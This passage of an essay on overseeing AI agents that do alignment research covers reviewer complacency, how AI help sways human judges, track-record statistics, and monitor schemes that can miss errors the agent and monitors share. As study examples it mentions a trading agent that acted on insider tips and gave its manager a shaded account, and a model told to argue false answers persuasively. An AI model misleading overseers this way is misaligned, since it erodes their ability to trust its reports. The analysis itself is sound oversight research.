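Lermen estimates that 10,000 agents, each producing about 1,000 tokens per second, would generate roughly a trillion tokens per day. A token is a word or part of a word, and Lermen counts each one as a word. If 1,000 researchers each read 250 words per minute for 40 hours a week, they would read 600 million words a week, or nearly 90 million a day. The agents would therefore produce about 10,000 times as much as the researchers could read.

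Lermen then assumes that the number of agents grows with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling about every seven months. The ratio would rise from 10,000 in September 2026 to around a million four years later. This estimate leaves out any improvement in software efficiency.

Some of these assumptions are generous. The speed comes from a report about one model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and thousands of agents with experiments to run might average much less. Lermen expects that when some agents are idle, waiting for results, others will use the spare computing power. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the agents will still write a hundred times more than 1,000 full-time readers can read.

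A better objection is that nobody needs to read every token. Most of the output would be intermediate reasoning, abandoned code and records of routine experiments, and a trillion tokens might contain only a few hundred results worth knowing about. The head of a large human laboratory does not read every notebook either, and relies on papers, meetings and the occasional close look at something odd.

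This is a fair reply, but at this scale an AI system will have to find those results and write them up. It must decide which failed runs to mention, which odd results to treat as noise and which assumptions to spell out. Even an honest system cannot report a leak of test questions that it has not noticed. A second system could write the summary instead, but different models often make the same mistakes.

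Summaries therefore limit how many flaws reviewers can catch, however carefully they read. Suppose only 30% of flaws leave any trace in the summary. Even a perfect reader will find at most 15 of the 50 flawed reports, and the apparent error rate will be no more than 1.5%. The reader has good reason to feel thorough, and the low error rate seems to justify less checking. The auditors in Luo and colleagues' study faced a similar limit when they had only the manuscript.

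Developers could use AI to direct human attention as well as to summarise. Lermen mentions a proposal from Google DeepMind in which cheap monitors pass uncertain cases to more capable ones. This could save people a lot of time, and it should work well if the monitors reliably detect their own uncertainty. But if the agent and the monitors all overlooked an honest error, none of them would register uncertainty, so the monitors would not pass it on. Lermen also points out that such a scheme is circular, because it needs a reliable AI overseer, and building one is among the goals of the alignment research it would oversee.

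Reviewers can reduce this dependence by choosing some reports at random and reading all the material they are based on. They would cover only a tiny part of the work, but the AI systems would not have chosen which part. However, reviewers would spend most of their time on reports with nothing wrong, and organisations find that kind of work easiest to cut.

### Deadlines, competition and checks that find nothing

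How much a reviewer checks is rarely up to the reviewer alone. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) discusses why people rely on language models more than the models' abilities justify. Even skilled professionals may accept plausible but wrong output, especially if they lack the time or resources to evaluate it. In one of the paper's examples, lawyers submitted a court brief with six citations to nonexistent cases. When a task demands more than people can process, they may default to accepting the model's answer.

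Ibrahim and colleagues also discuss how an organisation can signal that oversight is impossible or unnecessary, either by treating an AI system as authoritative or by giving people an interface that makes approval effortless. A new reviewer who sees senior colleagues approve reports in five minutes will learn that quick approval is expected, whatever the written policy requires.

Deadlines change the calculation even for a reviewer who knows the true error rate. Suppose five colleagues must wait while the reviewer spends 4 hours on a check. The check now takes up 24 hours of working time, and it saves time on average only if the error rate is above 24/160, or 15%. At the true rate of 5%, the team is better off, by its own accounting, if the reviewer approves the report without checking it. The pressure to skip checks grows as agents get faster, because more work is waiting for each human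 decision.

Competition between developers has a similar effect on a larger scale. A company that delays a model for a month while people repeat the main experiments may fall a month behind a rival that doesn't. The rival's managers may skip this step without being reckless, because having reviewers check less can make their record look just as good, or better.

Reviewers also tend to get little credit for checking. In the earlier example, they spend 4 hours on each of 1,000 reports, or 4,000 hours in total, and 960 of their checks find nothing. The 40 flaws they catch would have wasted 8,000 hours, so checking saves twice as much time as it takes. But the 4,000 hours appear in every budget, while nobody sees the 8,000 hours saved because the wasted work never happens.

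Suppose a manager asks the reviewers to spend only one hour on each report, and the catch rate falls to 20%. The company immediately saves 3,000 hours of review. It also misses 30 more flaws, which will eventually waste 6,000 hours, so the change loses 3,000 hours overall. The manager will see the saving this quarter, along with a fall in the agent's apparent error rate from 4% to 1%. The losses will come later, in other people's projects, and may be hard to trace to the decision. I expect few organisations would reverse such a change.

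### When is it right to check less?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling operators complacent. Aerossurance quotes their argument that the term is used to blame operators for failing to detect signals when the real fault may be poor system design. They also argued that missing a failure does not prove complacency. An operator with ten instruments cannot watch them all at once, and should look least often at the one that hardly ever fails. Eventually that instrument will fail while the operator is looking at another, so even an operator following the best possible strategy will miss some failures.

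To show that a reviewer is complacent, one therefore has to work out the optimal checking rate and show that the reviewer checked less. By this standard, reducing checks is often sensible. If an agent's true error rate were 1%, checking all 1,000 reports would take 4,000 hours and save only 1,600 hours. The reviewer's time would be better spent on riskier work.

The objection weakens some of the evidence for complacency. In Parasuraman and colleagues' simulation, people also had to do a tracking task and manage a fuel supply, so perhaps those with a highly reliable routine were right to check the routine less. This explanation works less well for people whose routine was consistently unreliable, because they had good reason to keep watching it. Yet they were also part of the constant-reliability condition, in which detection was worse. The results do not show what the best strategy was for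 either group.

The objection is also largely right about blame. Each reviewer in the feedback loop acts reasonably on the available record. Checking can decline without anyone being lazy or foolish, because the record improves when checking gets worse. Innes-Jones similarly suggests discussing how people perceive risk and how much of it they tolerate, instead of complacency. The reviewer who stops checking once they believe the error rate is 1.25% perceives the risk wrongly. The manager who accepts a 5% error rate to meet a deadline may perceive the risk correctly but tolerate too much of it. Better records would help the reviewer but make little difference to the manager.

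However, the best choice given a reviewer's beliefs can be far from optimal if those beliefs are wrong. A misleading record can therefore make even a perfectly conscientious reviewer complacent.

The optimal checking rate also depends on the value of finding out that the record is wrong. A reviewer who believes the error rate is 1% would expect each check to take 4 hours and save 1.6 on average, so a sample of 50 checks would lose a net 120 hours. But if the true rate is 5%, going back to full checking would save a net 4,000 hours over the next 1,000 reports. Even with only a 50% chance of revealing the problem, the sample is worthwhile if the reviewer thinks there is at least about a 6% chance that the true rate is 5%. After a long run of good results from a changing series of agents, it would be hard to justify putting that chance any lower.

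The calculation changes much more when a missed flaw could be catastrophic. With a 4-hour check that catches 80% of flaws, the threshold depends on the cost of a miss:

| Cost of a missed flaw | Error rate above which checking pays |
|---|---|
| 200 hours | 1 in 40 |
| 20,000 hours | 1 in 4,000 |
| 2 million hours | 1 in 400,000 |

Two million hours is roughly a year's work for 1,000 people, and deploying an unsafe AI system could cause a far greater loss. A few hundred or even a few thousand good reports are not enough to establish that the error rate is below 1 in 400,000. Moray and Inagaki's standard excuses a good deal of light checking elsewhere, but for a load-bearing result, one whose failure would overturn the overall safety assessment, the optimal checking rate is therefore practically 100%.

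Much longer checks are also justified when a lot of later work depends on a result. Suppose there is a 1% chance that such a result is flawed, and missing the flaw would waste 2 million hours. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 95% would save an average of 0.15 × 0.01 × 2 million, or 3,000 hours. A developer could reasonably have someone spend more than a year re-examining that one result's code, data and reasoning. Nobody could do this for every report, so reviewers would have to spend less time on minor results to leave enough for the important ones.

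The reviewer may lack the incentive to check often enough. The reviewer and the developer pay for the audit, while most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people. The checking rate that is best for the company can therefore be much too low for everyone else.

Reviewers also need to know which results other work depends on, and this can change after they approve a result. A reviewer might sensibly spend ten minutes on a report that proposes a new metric and seems minor. Once many later experiments rely on the metric, the report needs a deep audit, but reviewers will have little reason to reopen it unless somebody tracks what depends on it.

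## What happens when people check AI work today?

The catch rates in the examples so far were invented, but several recent experiments have measured something close to real ones, using questions whose answers the experimenters already knew. None of them tested alignment researchers reviewing an agent's research reports. The nearest substitute is a large study of questions that come up when people oversee AI systems.

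### Judging AI behaviour with a model's help

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions. They chose tasks on which both people and models make plenty of mistakes. Some questions asked whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, or whether an agent had behaved suspiciously. Others tested factual knowledge, reasoning or judgements about fairness.

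At least three people answered each question under each of three conditions, and their most common answer counted as the group's. In the first condition, they worked alone. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave them up to three possible answers with a short reason for each, in random order and without showing which one it rated highest. In the third, Gemini 3 Flash broke the question into smaller ones, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person. Both kinds of help were meant to keep people thinking for themselves.

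On average, AI help made little difference to people's accuracy. People working alone were right 62.5% of the time, compared with 61.7% with Sonnet's candidate answers and 64.5% with Gemini's subtasks. But Shi and colleagues found that the effect depended on whether the model got the question right by itself. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6% with its help, and on those Gemini got wrong, from 36.2% to 21.8%. On the questions the models got right, accuracy rose by 7.3 points with Sonnet's help and 11.5 points with Gemini's.

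The averages hide this because the losses and gains nearly cancel. For every 1,000 questions, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Condition | People right, model wrong | People right, model right | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, compared with Sonnet | 127 of 347 | 498 of 653 | 625 |
| With Sonnet's candidate answers | 71 of 347 | 546 of 653 | 617 |
| Alone, compared with Gemini | 132 of 366 | 493 of 634 | 625 |
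| With Gemini's subtasks | 80 of 366 | 565 of 634 | 645 |

With Sonnet's help, people lost 56 right answers on questions the model got wrong and gained 48 on questions it got right. The losses matter more for a reviewer, because disagreeing with the model when it is wrong can prevent a mistake, while agreeing when it is right leaves the result unchanged. On the questions Sonnet got wrong, people did a little over half as well with its help as without it.

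As models improve, average accuracy becomes a worse guide to how well reviewers catch errors. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time. A reviewer who copies every answer will also score 95% but catch none of its errors. One who works alone, with the same accuracy as the people in the Sonnet comparison, will score only about 74% but catch more than a third of them. A developer that ranked reviewers by average accuracy would prefer the one who copies.

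The table also shows that people made most of the mistakes even without bad advice. Of the 347 questions Sonnet got wrong, people working alone also got 220 wrong, and Sonnet's help added another 56. Some of those 220 may reflect a lack of effort, but many of the questions were probably too hard. If so, stopping people from relying on the model would recover only a minority of the missed errors.

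### How the help misled people

People often missed the right answer even when it was among those they were shown. On the deception questions, Sonnet's top choice was sometimes wrong while another answer on its list was right. In these cases, people who picked an answer from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, though they could not see which was Sonnet's top choice. Perhaps Sonnet gave more convincing reasons for that answer.

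In one case, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and then told its manager that it had considered the tips but not acted on them directly. The reference answer is that this message is not deceptive, because it discloses the tips. All three people working alone agreed. All three who saw Sonnet's suggestions called the message deceptive, with less confidence than those who had worked alone. They seem to have followed the model despite doubts.

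Gemini's subtasks could mislead people even when they worked quite hard. In one question, people chose which of two replies better suited a user who was worried about writing for streaming audiences. People working alone took between 27 and 80 seconds, and all chose the reply the user had preferred. With Gemini's help, people took between 57 and 347 seconds, and all chose the other reply. Gemini had already answered a series of smaller questions in favour of that reply, so people probably spent much of the extra time reading its reasoning. The right answer is only a recorded preference, and the raters had not seen the earlier conversation, so choosing the other reply wasn't clearly an error. Still, the example shows how a person can take longer over a decision without checking it more independently.

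Both methods raised accuracy on the fairness questions by more than 30 percentage points. But on detailed plans for unsafe household tasks, people judged 89.7% correctly on their own, 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. With Sonnet, they misjudged nearly one dangerous plan in five, up from about one in ten.

### How much can this study show?

Shi and colleagues call their comparisons observational, because they collected data for the conditions in separate studies and cannot show that people were assigned at random. Some groups were also very small. Only 11 people made all the unaided judgements about household robots, so part of the apparent damage there could be due to those people being unusually careful.

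Differences between the groups are a less convincing explanation for the main result. If the people who received help were less able or less careful, they should have done worse whether the model was right or wrong. But they did worse when it was wrong and better when it was right, as one would expect if they were following it.

The raters were paid online workers rather than alignment researchers. Each method used only one model, so the results don't separate the effect of the method from that of the model. The assistants sometimes lacked the web search that the models had used when answering alone, which makes the 26-point fall in accuracy on factual questions with Sonnet's help hard to interpret. Most importantly for complacency, the study did not test whether people checked less as they gained experience with a model.

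### Could people review only the doubtful cases?

The study gives good reason to want people's independent opinions. Someone who always knew whether to use Sonnet's answer or the one people gave working alone would be right 78.0% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet. People were less accurate overall than either model, but on seven of the eight datasets they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did. A second model is therefore not always a good substitute for a person, even if it is more accurate.

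Nobody has such perfect knowledge, so Shi and colleagues tested rules for choosing between the two answers, mostly based on confidence. They tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing. Even with the best rule for each combination, the result averaged 0.3 points worse than always using the more accurate source.

The rules did especially badly on safety. On the datasets about robots, deception and suspicious agents, a rule based on how consistently the model answered and two based on the content of the question all missed the same 59% or so of the corrections people could have made. On the unsafe household tasks, 39 human corrections went unused because Sonnet gave the same wrong answer every time. The monitors described earlier, which pass on only the cases they score as uncertain, could miss errors in the same way.

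### Experts who already had the right answer

Medicine offers better evidence about experts, because researchers can give doctors questions with known answers and see how they respond to bad advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI system's answer and its cited sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the AI's answer and could then change their own answer.

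The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones, so most hospitals would probably be glad to have the system. But again, the average doesn't show how the physicians did when the AI was wrong. In 48 cases, the AI disagreed with a physician whose first answer was right, and the physician gave up that answer in 17 of them, or about 35%.

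The citations seem to have mattered a great deal. Physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought none of the sources supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These physicians did check the AI's work by reading and judging each source, but the check itself seemed to confirm the mistake.

A research agent's report will also come with evidence, such as graphs, references and the results of its own tests. If the agent has honestly misread that evidence, reviewers who inspect it could be more easily persuaded than those who ignore it. However, Chanda and colleagues did not control which sources the physicians found convincing. Physicians already inclined to accept the AI's answer may have judged its sources more generously, so the citations may not have caused the whole difference.

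Other medical results are less worrying. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which pathologists reviewed cases with and without AI. Accuracy got worse after AI help in only 32 observations (0.6%), and 12 of these met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong AI answer.

These percentages are small partly because the AI was seldom wrong, so the trial's headline figure of 0.6% reflects the AI's accuracy more than how well people checked it. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and the 12 strict cases are about one in ten of those errors. That is still much better than the physicians did in Chanda and colleagues' study, although this count includes cases the pathologists might have got wrong without the AI. Experts with a familiar task and good evidence in front of them can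 evidently resist a lot of bad advice.

### Does a good record make bad advice more persuasive?

An experiment with radiologists addresses the worry about track records more directly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. To establish the system's credibility, they made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

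When the suggestion was wrong, the least experienced radiologists rated only 19.8% of mammograms correctly, compared with 79.7% when it was right. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists rated only 45.5% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82.3% when it was right.

The experiment can't show that the ten good suggestions led the radiologists to follow the bad ones. All the radiologists saw the good suggestions first, so there was no comparison group that had seen a worse record or none. They might have followed the bad suggestions just as readily on the first mammogram. The comparison with correct suggestions may also exaggerate the damage, because those suggestions may have raised accuracy above what the radiologists would have achieved alone.

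In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) varied an AI's track record to test whether it affected psychology students' trust. In their first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the correct answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. The students learned the correct answer after each of these. In the fifth, the model argued against the student's own answer to a question they had felt unsure about.

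The model won the fifth argument with 95% of students if it had been right in all the earlier ones, 80% if its record was mixed and 61% if it had always been wrong. When it argued for a false answer, it won 96% of the time after a perfect record and 71% after a mixed one. Those two figures come from only 24 and 21 students, so the true gap could be quite different. Still, the experiment suggests that a short run of good advice can make people more willing to accept bad advice.

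When students didn't learn the right answers, talking with a model several times gave them almost no idea whether to trust it. Across the experiments, these students followed a helpful model 38% of the time and a consistently wrong one 48% of the time. Students who did learn the right answers followed the helpful model 67% of the time and the consistently wrong one 21% of the time.

Jones and colleagues also found that trust mostly started high and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. Some trust did come from experience, since in the first experiment the reliable model won 80% of disagreements in the first conversation and 95% by the fourth. But much of it was there from the beginning, so even a new reviewer may need to see mistakes before becoming careful.

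A student in the feedback condition learned within minutes that the model had been wrong. In alignment research, reviewers may learn of a mistake only after deployment, so their trust could stay near its starting level whether the agent's work was good or bad.

These students were not experts, and on average they talked to the model for just over a minute. Jones and colleagues also told the model to argue as persuasively as it could and permitted it to make false claims. An honest research agent isn't given those instructions, but it will still make the best case for a conclusion it mistakenly believes. Researchers with a week to study a report should do better than the students. Their advantage will be smaller when they have little idea of the answer, as in the fifth conversation.

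AI help can also become less useful as people gain practice, even if they don't become complacent. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), people checked facts in text written by Google's Gemini models. They relied too much on the AI's help when it showed a verdict and confidence level, but not when it showed only search results and evidence. As they got better at the task, the evidence stopped helping, and help that steered them towards an answer became harmful. The results of testing a review process only at the start of a project may therefore be misleading a few months later.

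### Twice the code, but no more reversals

Laboratory experiments show how people behave when they are being studied, but programming provides some evidence from ordinary work because teams keep detailed records of the code they accept. Teams merge a change by adding it to the shared code and revert it by later removing it. He and colleagues (July 2026) studied 802 developers whose output doubled while their merge and revert rates stayed flat.

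This is mildly reassuring. If reviewers had begun to approve a flood of obviously broken code, teams would probably have had to revert a larger share of it. But the revert rate, like an agent's apparent error rate, depends partly on how many flaws people find:

revert rate = share of merged changes with a flaw × share of those flaws that lead to a revert

Suppose a team merges 1,000 changes, 40 of them flawed, and later finds and reverts half of the flawed ones. It has reverted 20 changes, or 2% of the total. Then its output doubles and its reviewers get worse. It merges 2,000 changes, 160 of them flawed, and later finds and reverts only a quarter of the flawed ones. That makes 40 reverts, which is still 2%, but the number of flawed changes left in the code has risen from 20 to 120.

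The share of flaws that people discover could easily fall. If the number of developers stays the same while the code doubles, each part gets less human attention, both before and after merging. People also often fix a flaw with a new change instead of reverting the old one, and an AI system that makes such fixes easy would lower the revert rate further.

A flat merge rate is just as ambiguous. The AI's code may be as good as what people wrote before, or it may be worse and reviewers may have lowered their standards by about the same amount. To find out which, someone would have to thoroughly examine a random sample of merged changes. It would also help to know how long people spent on each review, because the average change got less time unless total reviewing time doubled along with the output.

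Records of failures have a similar weakness, because they include only failures that somebody noticed and reported. Ibrahim and colleagues searched a public database of AI incidents for cases in which people had relied on a system without adequate checks. The number of these cases rose between 2015 and 2025 as more people used AI, and they made up a sustained share of all reported incidents. But the number could fall if people became worse at noticing failures.

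Programmers often learn that code is bad because it crashes, produces strange results or annoys a customer. Mistakes in alignment research may stay hidden for longer, so a low rate of withdrawn results there would be even weaker evidence of sound review.

### Researchers who said no

Experts sometimes reject an AI agent's research. Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) gave AI agents two research questions that human researchers had already worked on. Those researchers reviewed what the agents produced and rejected both results.

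This is a counterexample to the idea that people will approve anything an AI system gives them. It is also closer to alignment research than the medical studies are, because the reviewers were judging open-ended AI research, where a result can fail for reasons that no answer key would list.

The conditions were close to ideal, though. The reviewers had worked on the same questions themselves, so they knew which parts were difficult and could compare the results with their own. They had only two results to review and hadn't already seen a long run of good ones from the same agents. A reviewer at an AI company will often face a question that nobody has answered yet, and may have approved the agent's last thirty reports.

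Two rejections also don't show how well the reviewers could tell sound work from flawed work, because someone who rejects everything will catch every error. To measure this, an experiment has to include sound results too and count how many of them the reviewer rejects.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies directly tests complacency in the way described earlier, by measuring whether alignment researchers catch fewer flaws after a long run of sound reports. In the simpler version of that test, researchers would unknowingly receive faulty outputs or a faulty model. The person who proposed it had already coined the term "discernment gap" for the growing difficulty of catching subtle but critical errors in AI-generated safety research.

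The reasoning was that people who miss fairly simple flaws are unlikely to catch harder ones. The author later came to doubt the design, without spelling out why, but thinks a similar one might work. Two researchers who heard a short pitch were also more enthusiastic about the question than about the method. In the closest existing work the author could point to, teams of interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, examined a model that somebody had tampered with. That mainly tests the teams' tools and doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice a flaw in a report they expected to be sound.

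A workable study would need to distinguish reviewers who miss flaws because they don't look for them from reviewers who look but can't recognize them. One way is to give the same test reports to three groups. A "warned" group learns that some of the reports contain a serious flaw. A "clean-record" group gets no warning and has just reviewed thirty sound reports from the same agent. A "patchy-record" group also gets no warning, but has found several flaws in the thirty reports it reviewed.

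Suppose the warned group catches 60% of the flaws in the test reports, the patchy-record group 50% and the clean-record group 30%. The 40% that the warned group misses is roughly what reviewers can't see even when they try. The 20-point gap between the other two groups is the effect of the clean record. Better tools might help with the 40%, and changing how people review could recover some of the 20 points. If all three groups caught 60%, complacency would be a much smaller worry than the difficulty of the work.

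The experimenters would also have to record how long each reviewer spent and which files they opened. These records would distinguish reviewers who never opened the data from those who studied the flawed table for an hour and still approved the report, probably because they could not recognize the flaw.

Such an experiment would take a lot of reviewers' time. It would need about 80 flawed reports per group to distinguish reliably between catch rates of 80% and 60%. If 5% of reports are flawed, as in the earlier examples, each group would have to review 1,600 reports. At 4 hours per report, two groups would need 12,800 hours, or more than six years of full-time work for one person. The experimenters could save time by making flaws more common, but reviewers who keep finding flaws will become suspicious, and the experiment would no longer test complacency.

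A developer could run this experiment with less extra work than an outside researcher by mixing the test reports into its ordinary review queue, since its staff would have to read most of the other reports anyway. The staff would need to consent in advance to some deception without learning when it would happen. The experimenters would also have to withdraw every flawed report before anyone used it in a real safety decision.

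Choosing which flaws to plant may be the hardest part of testing reviewers. Leaking test questions into the training data is easy, but planting a flaw in a judgement about what an experiment shows is much harder, because experts may disagree about whether it is a flaw. One solution is to find results that reviewers accepted but later work overturned, and give the original reports to people who don't know the outcome. There may be few suitable cases, and all of them will be mistakes that somebody eventually found. Reviewers could catch a much smaller share of the mistakes that nobody has found yet.

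## How much trust does a good track record earn?

Statistics can show how much a reviewer learns about an agent by checking thirty of its reports and finding them all sound. The calculation is simplest if the reviewer never misses an error and the errors are independent, meaning that an error in one report makes an error in another neither more nor less likely.

### What 100 clean results show

If an agent gets a fraction p of its results wrong, the chance that n independent results are all sound is:

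(1 − p)^n

An agent with a 10% error rate has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of producing 100 sound results in a row, so a clean record of that length is strong evidence against an error rate that high. But the chance is just under 5% for an agent with a 3% error rate, and 37% for one with a 1% error rate.

Statisticians often use 5% as the cut-off. Setting the formula equal to 0.05 gives the highest error rate that n clean results do not rule out:

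p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

Under the statistical "rule of three", a run of n checks with no errors is consistent with an error rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The upper bound is therefore about 10% after 30 clean results and 3% after 100. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, reviewers need about 3,000 clean results, which would take one person about six years at 4 hours per check. One error in 100 results raises the bound from 3% to 4.7%, and a team that finds one error needs about 4,700 results to get below 0.1%.

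Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* that the 95% here means only that software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that this particular agent is better than the bound, because that chance also depends on what people knew about the agent beforehand.

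### When reviewers miss errors, or errors come together

Now suppose that reviewers catch only 30% of errors, so the apparent error rate is 0.3p. A clean run of 100 shows that 0.3p is below about 3%, so p could be as high as 10%. Showing that p is below 0.1% now takes about 10,000 clean results.

If the catch rate might be as low as 10%, the bound is 30%. A clean record of any length gives no bound for a kind of error that reviewers cannot recognise at all.

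Correlation does more damage. If an agent misunderstands how to test for honesty, it will probably repeat the mistake in every report on the subject, and the tenth report reveals little that the first did not. A standard formula converts n results with correlation ρ between each pair into an equivalent number of independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation ρ of only 0.1, 100 results carry roughly as much information as 9 independent ones, and the bound rises to about 28%. Adding more results barely helps, because the equivalent number of independent results can't exceed 1/ρ, or 10.

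The 28% is an approximation. The formula is exact for estimating an average, but the chance of a run with no errors also depends on how the errors cluster. If the error rate varies smoothly between batches of work, the same correlation of 0.1 gives a bound of about 13%. If instead there is a one in ten chance that a shared assumption makes all 100 results right or all of them wrong, as in the earlier calculation with ten papers, the bound is 50%.

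| What is true of the 100 clean results | Error rate they leave open |
|---|---|
| Independent, and reviewers catch every error | 3% |
| Independent, and reviewers catch 30% of errors | 10% |
| Correlated at 0.1, and reviewers catch every error | about 28% |
| Reviewers catch 30% of errors, and the ones they would catch are correlated at 0.1 | about 93% |

The inputs are invented, but neither is extreme. The bottom row shows that two fairly ordinary weaknesses can make a perfect record of 100 results almost worthless as evidence.

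### Harder tasks and newer models

These bounds apply only to more work of the same kind. If 90 of the 100 results came from crisp tasks, such as writing code to a specification, only 10 are direct evidence about fuzzy ones, such as judging what an experiment shows. A reader told only "100 results, no errors" would not know this. Even with perfect checking, ten clean results leave open an error rate of up to 26% on the fuzzy tasks. If reviewers catch only 30% of the errors on those tasks, the rate could be up to 86%.

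Agents' track records are also likely to be weighted toward clear-cut tasks, because reviewers can judge those quickly and move on. Agents will therefore build up long records on work that people could have checked anyway.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the same difficulty for ordinary programs. A program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. They saw no way to use tests in one environment to predict how often a program would fail in a different one.

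A new model raises a similar problem. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish two ways experience with old products can mislead people about a new one. The sample may be too small, or the new product may not belong with the old ones because it differs in some important new way. A larger sample solves only the first problem. To solve the second, engineers would need a way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and none existed at the time. They ask whether a system that lands an aircraft automatically is similar to one that controls it throughout the flight, and how anyone would measure the similarity.

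Even if each new product did belong with the old ones, a developer would have few cases to learn from. For someone who starts with no idea how often a development method succeeds, the chance of success next time, after n successes in n attempts, is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

If each generation of agents counts as one attempt, a developer that has safely aligned five in a row still has a one in seven chance of failing with the sixth. Littlewood and Strigini think the assumptions behind this estimate are probably optimistic.

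The plan to automate alignment research relies on small steps from Agent N to Agent N+1. Engineers build trust this way, by improving one weak part at a time and keeping each version in service long enough to collect a convincing record. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that this approach works only if the parts interact in simple, well-understood ways. Strengthening one part of a structure can shift the strain to another that can't bear it, and a software fix can introduce a new fault. Training a new model is a much bigger change than replacing one part, and the next model may arrive before the current one has much of a record.

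A track record can still provide some evidence after a system or its operating conditions change. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, by Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), develops a way to use an old system's failure history when there is reason to think its replacement is better. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) illustrates how much such history might add, using the example of a self-driving vehicle that moves to new driving conditions, where 9% of scenarios are adverse, down from 14%. The calculation starts with 80% confidence that the vehicle is very reliable. After 200 failure-free scenarios in the new conditions, confidence that it is reliable enough is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free scenarios from the old conditions raises this only to about 89.9%. More old evidence would hardly help, because confidence is already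 close to a limit that depends on the starting assumptions.

The vehicle in this example moved to easier conditions. Research agents will usually move to harder ones, so their old records should add even less.

### What would justify carrying a record over?

The most direct evidence would come from hard questions whose answers people already know. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents research projects that people completed after the agents' training data ends. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes leaving alignment research from 2020 to 2025 out of the agents' training data and measuring how much of it they can discover. A developer could give the same projects to Agent N and Agent N+1, which would at least show whether the new agent is worse at tasks of this kind.

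After thirty such projects without an error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%. This bound is weak, but it is based on the right kind of work. Questions that people have already settled may still be easier than the ones that will matter most.

Another option is to use questions that an expert can judge but a novice can't. A novice who reviews an agent's work with some form of help is in roughly the position experts will be in later. The expert can then check how often the novice was right, which tests the review process as well as the agent.

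A good theory of generalisation (how training on some tasks affects performance on others) could also justify trusting an agent on new tasks because of its record on earlier ones. For example, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests and hope that it learns to design new ones. Bowkis and colleagues point out that if the existing tests do not reliably measure honesty, learning to predict their results may not help the agent design better ones. A theory that explained when such training transfers would be very valuable, but nobody has one yet.

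### The same problem in aircraft and nuclear reactors

Engineers who write software for aircraft and reactors faced these questions decades ago. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that this is less extreme than it sounds, since at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

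They then asked what an engineer with no other knowledge should conclude if a program runs for t₀ hours without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of 10 more is 99%, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. The engineer would have to watch a billion clean hours before the chance of another billion reached 50%.

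Fixing faults as they appear improves a program, but with diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini describe tests of a military-style command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find frequent faults first and are left with rare ones. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Developers who correct the mistakes reviewers notice in an agent's work should expect a similar pattern.

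In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculate how long testing would take. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 10 billion hours to see a single failure. That is 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, and still 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

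One way around this is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli accept the arithmetic but show that feasible testing cannot establish the independence. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours, but the true rate might be once in 10 million. A hundred years of testing would probably reveal no joint failure in either case, even though joint failures are a thousand times more frequent in one system than in the other.

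Experiments on less reliable programs gave good reason to doubt that separately written versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli report that Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini add that even versions with nothing in common will tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. A panel of AI reviewers will likewise tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to spot than others.

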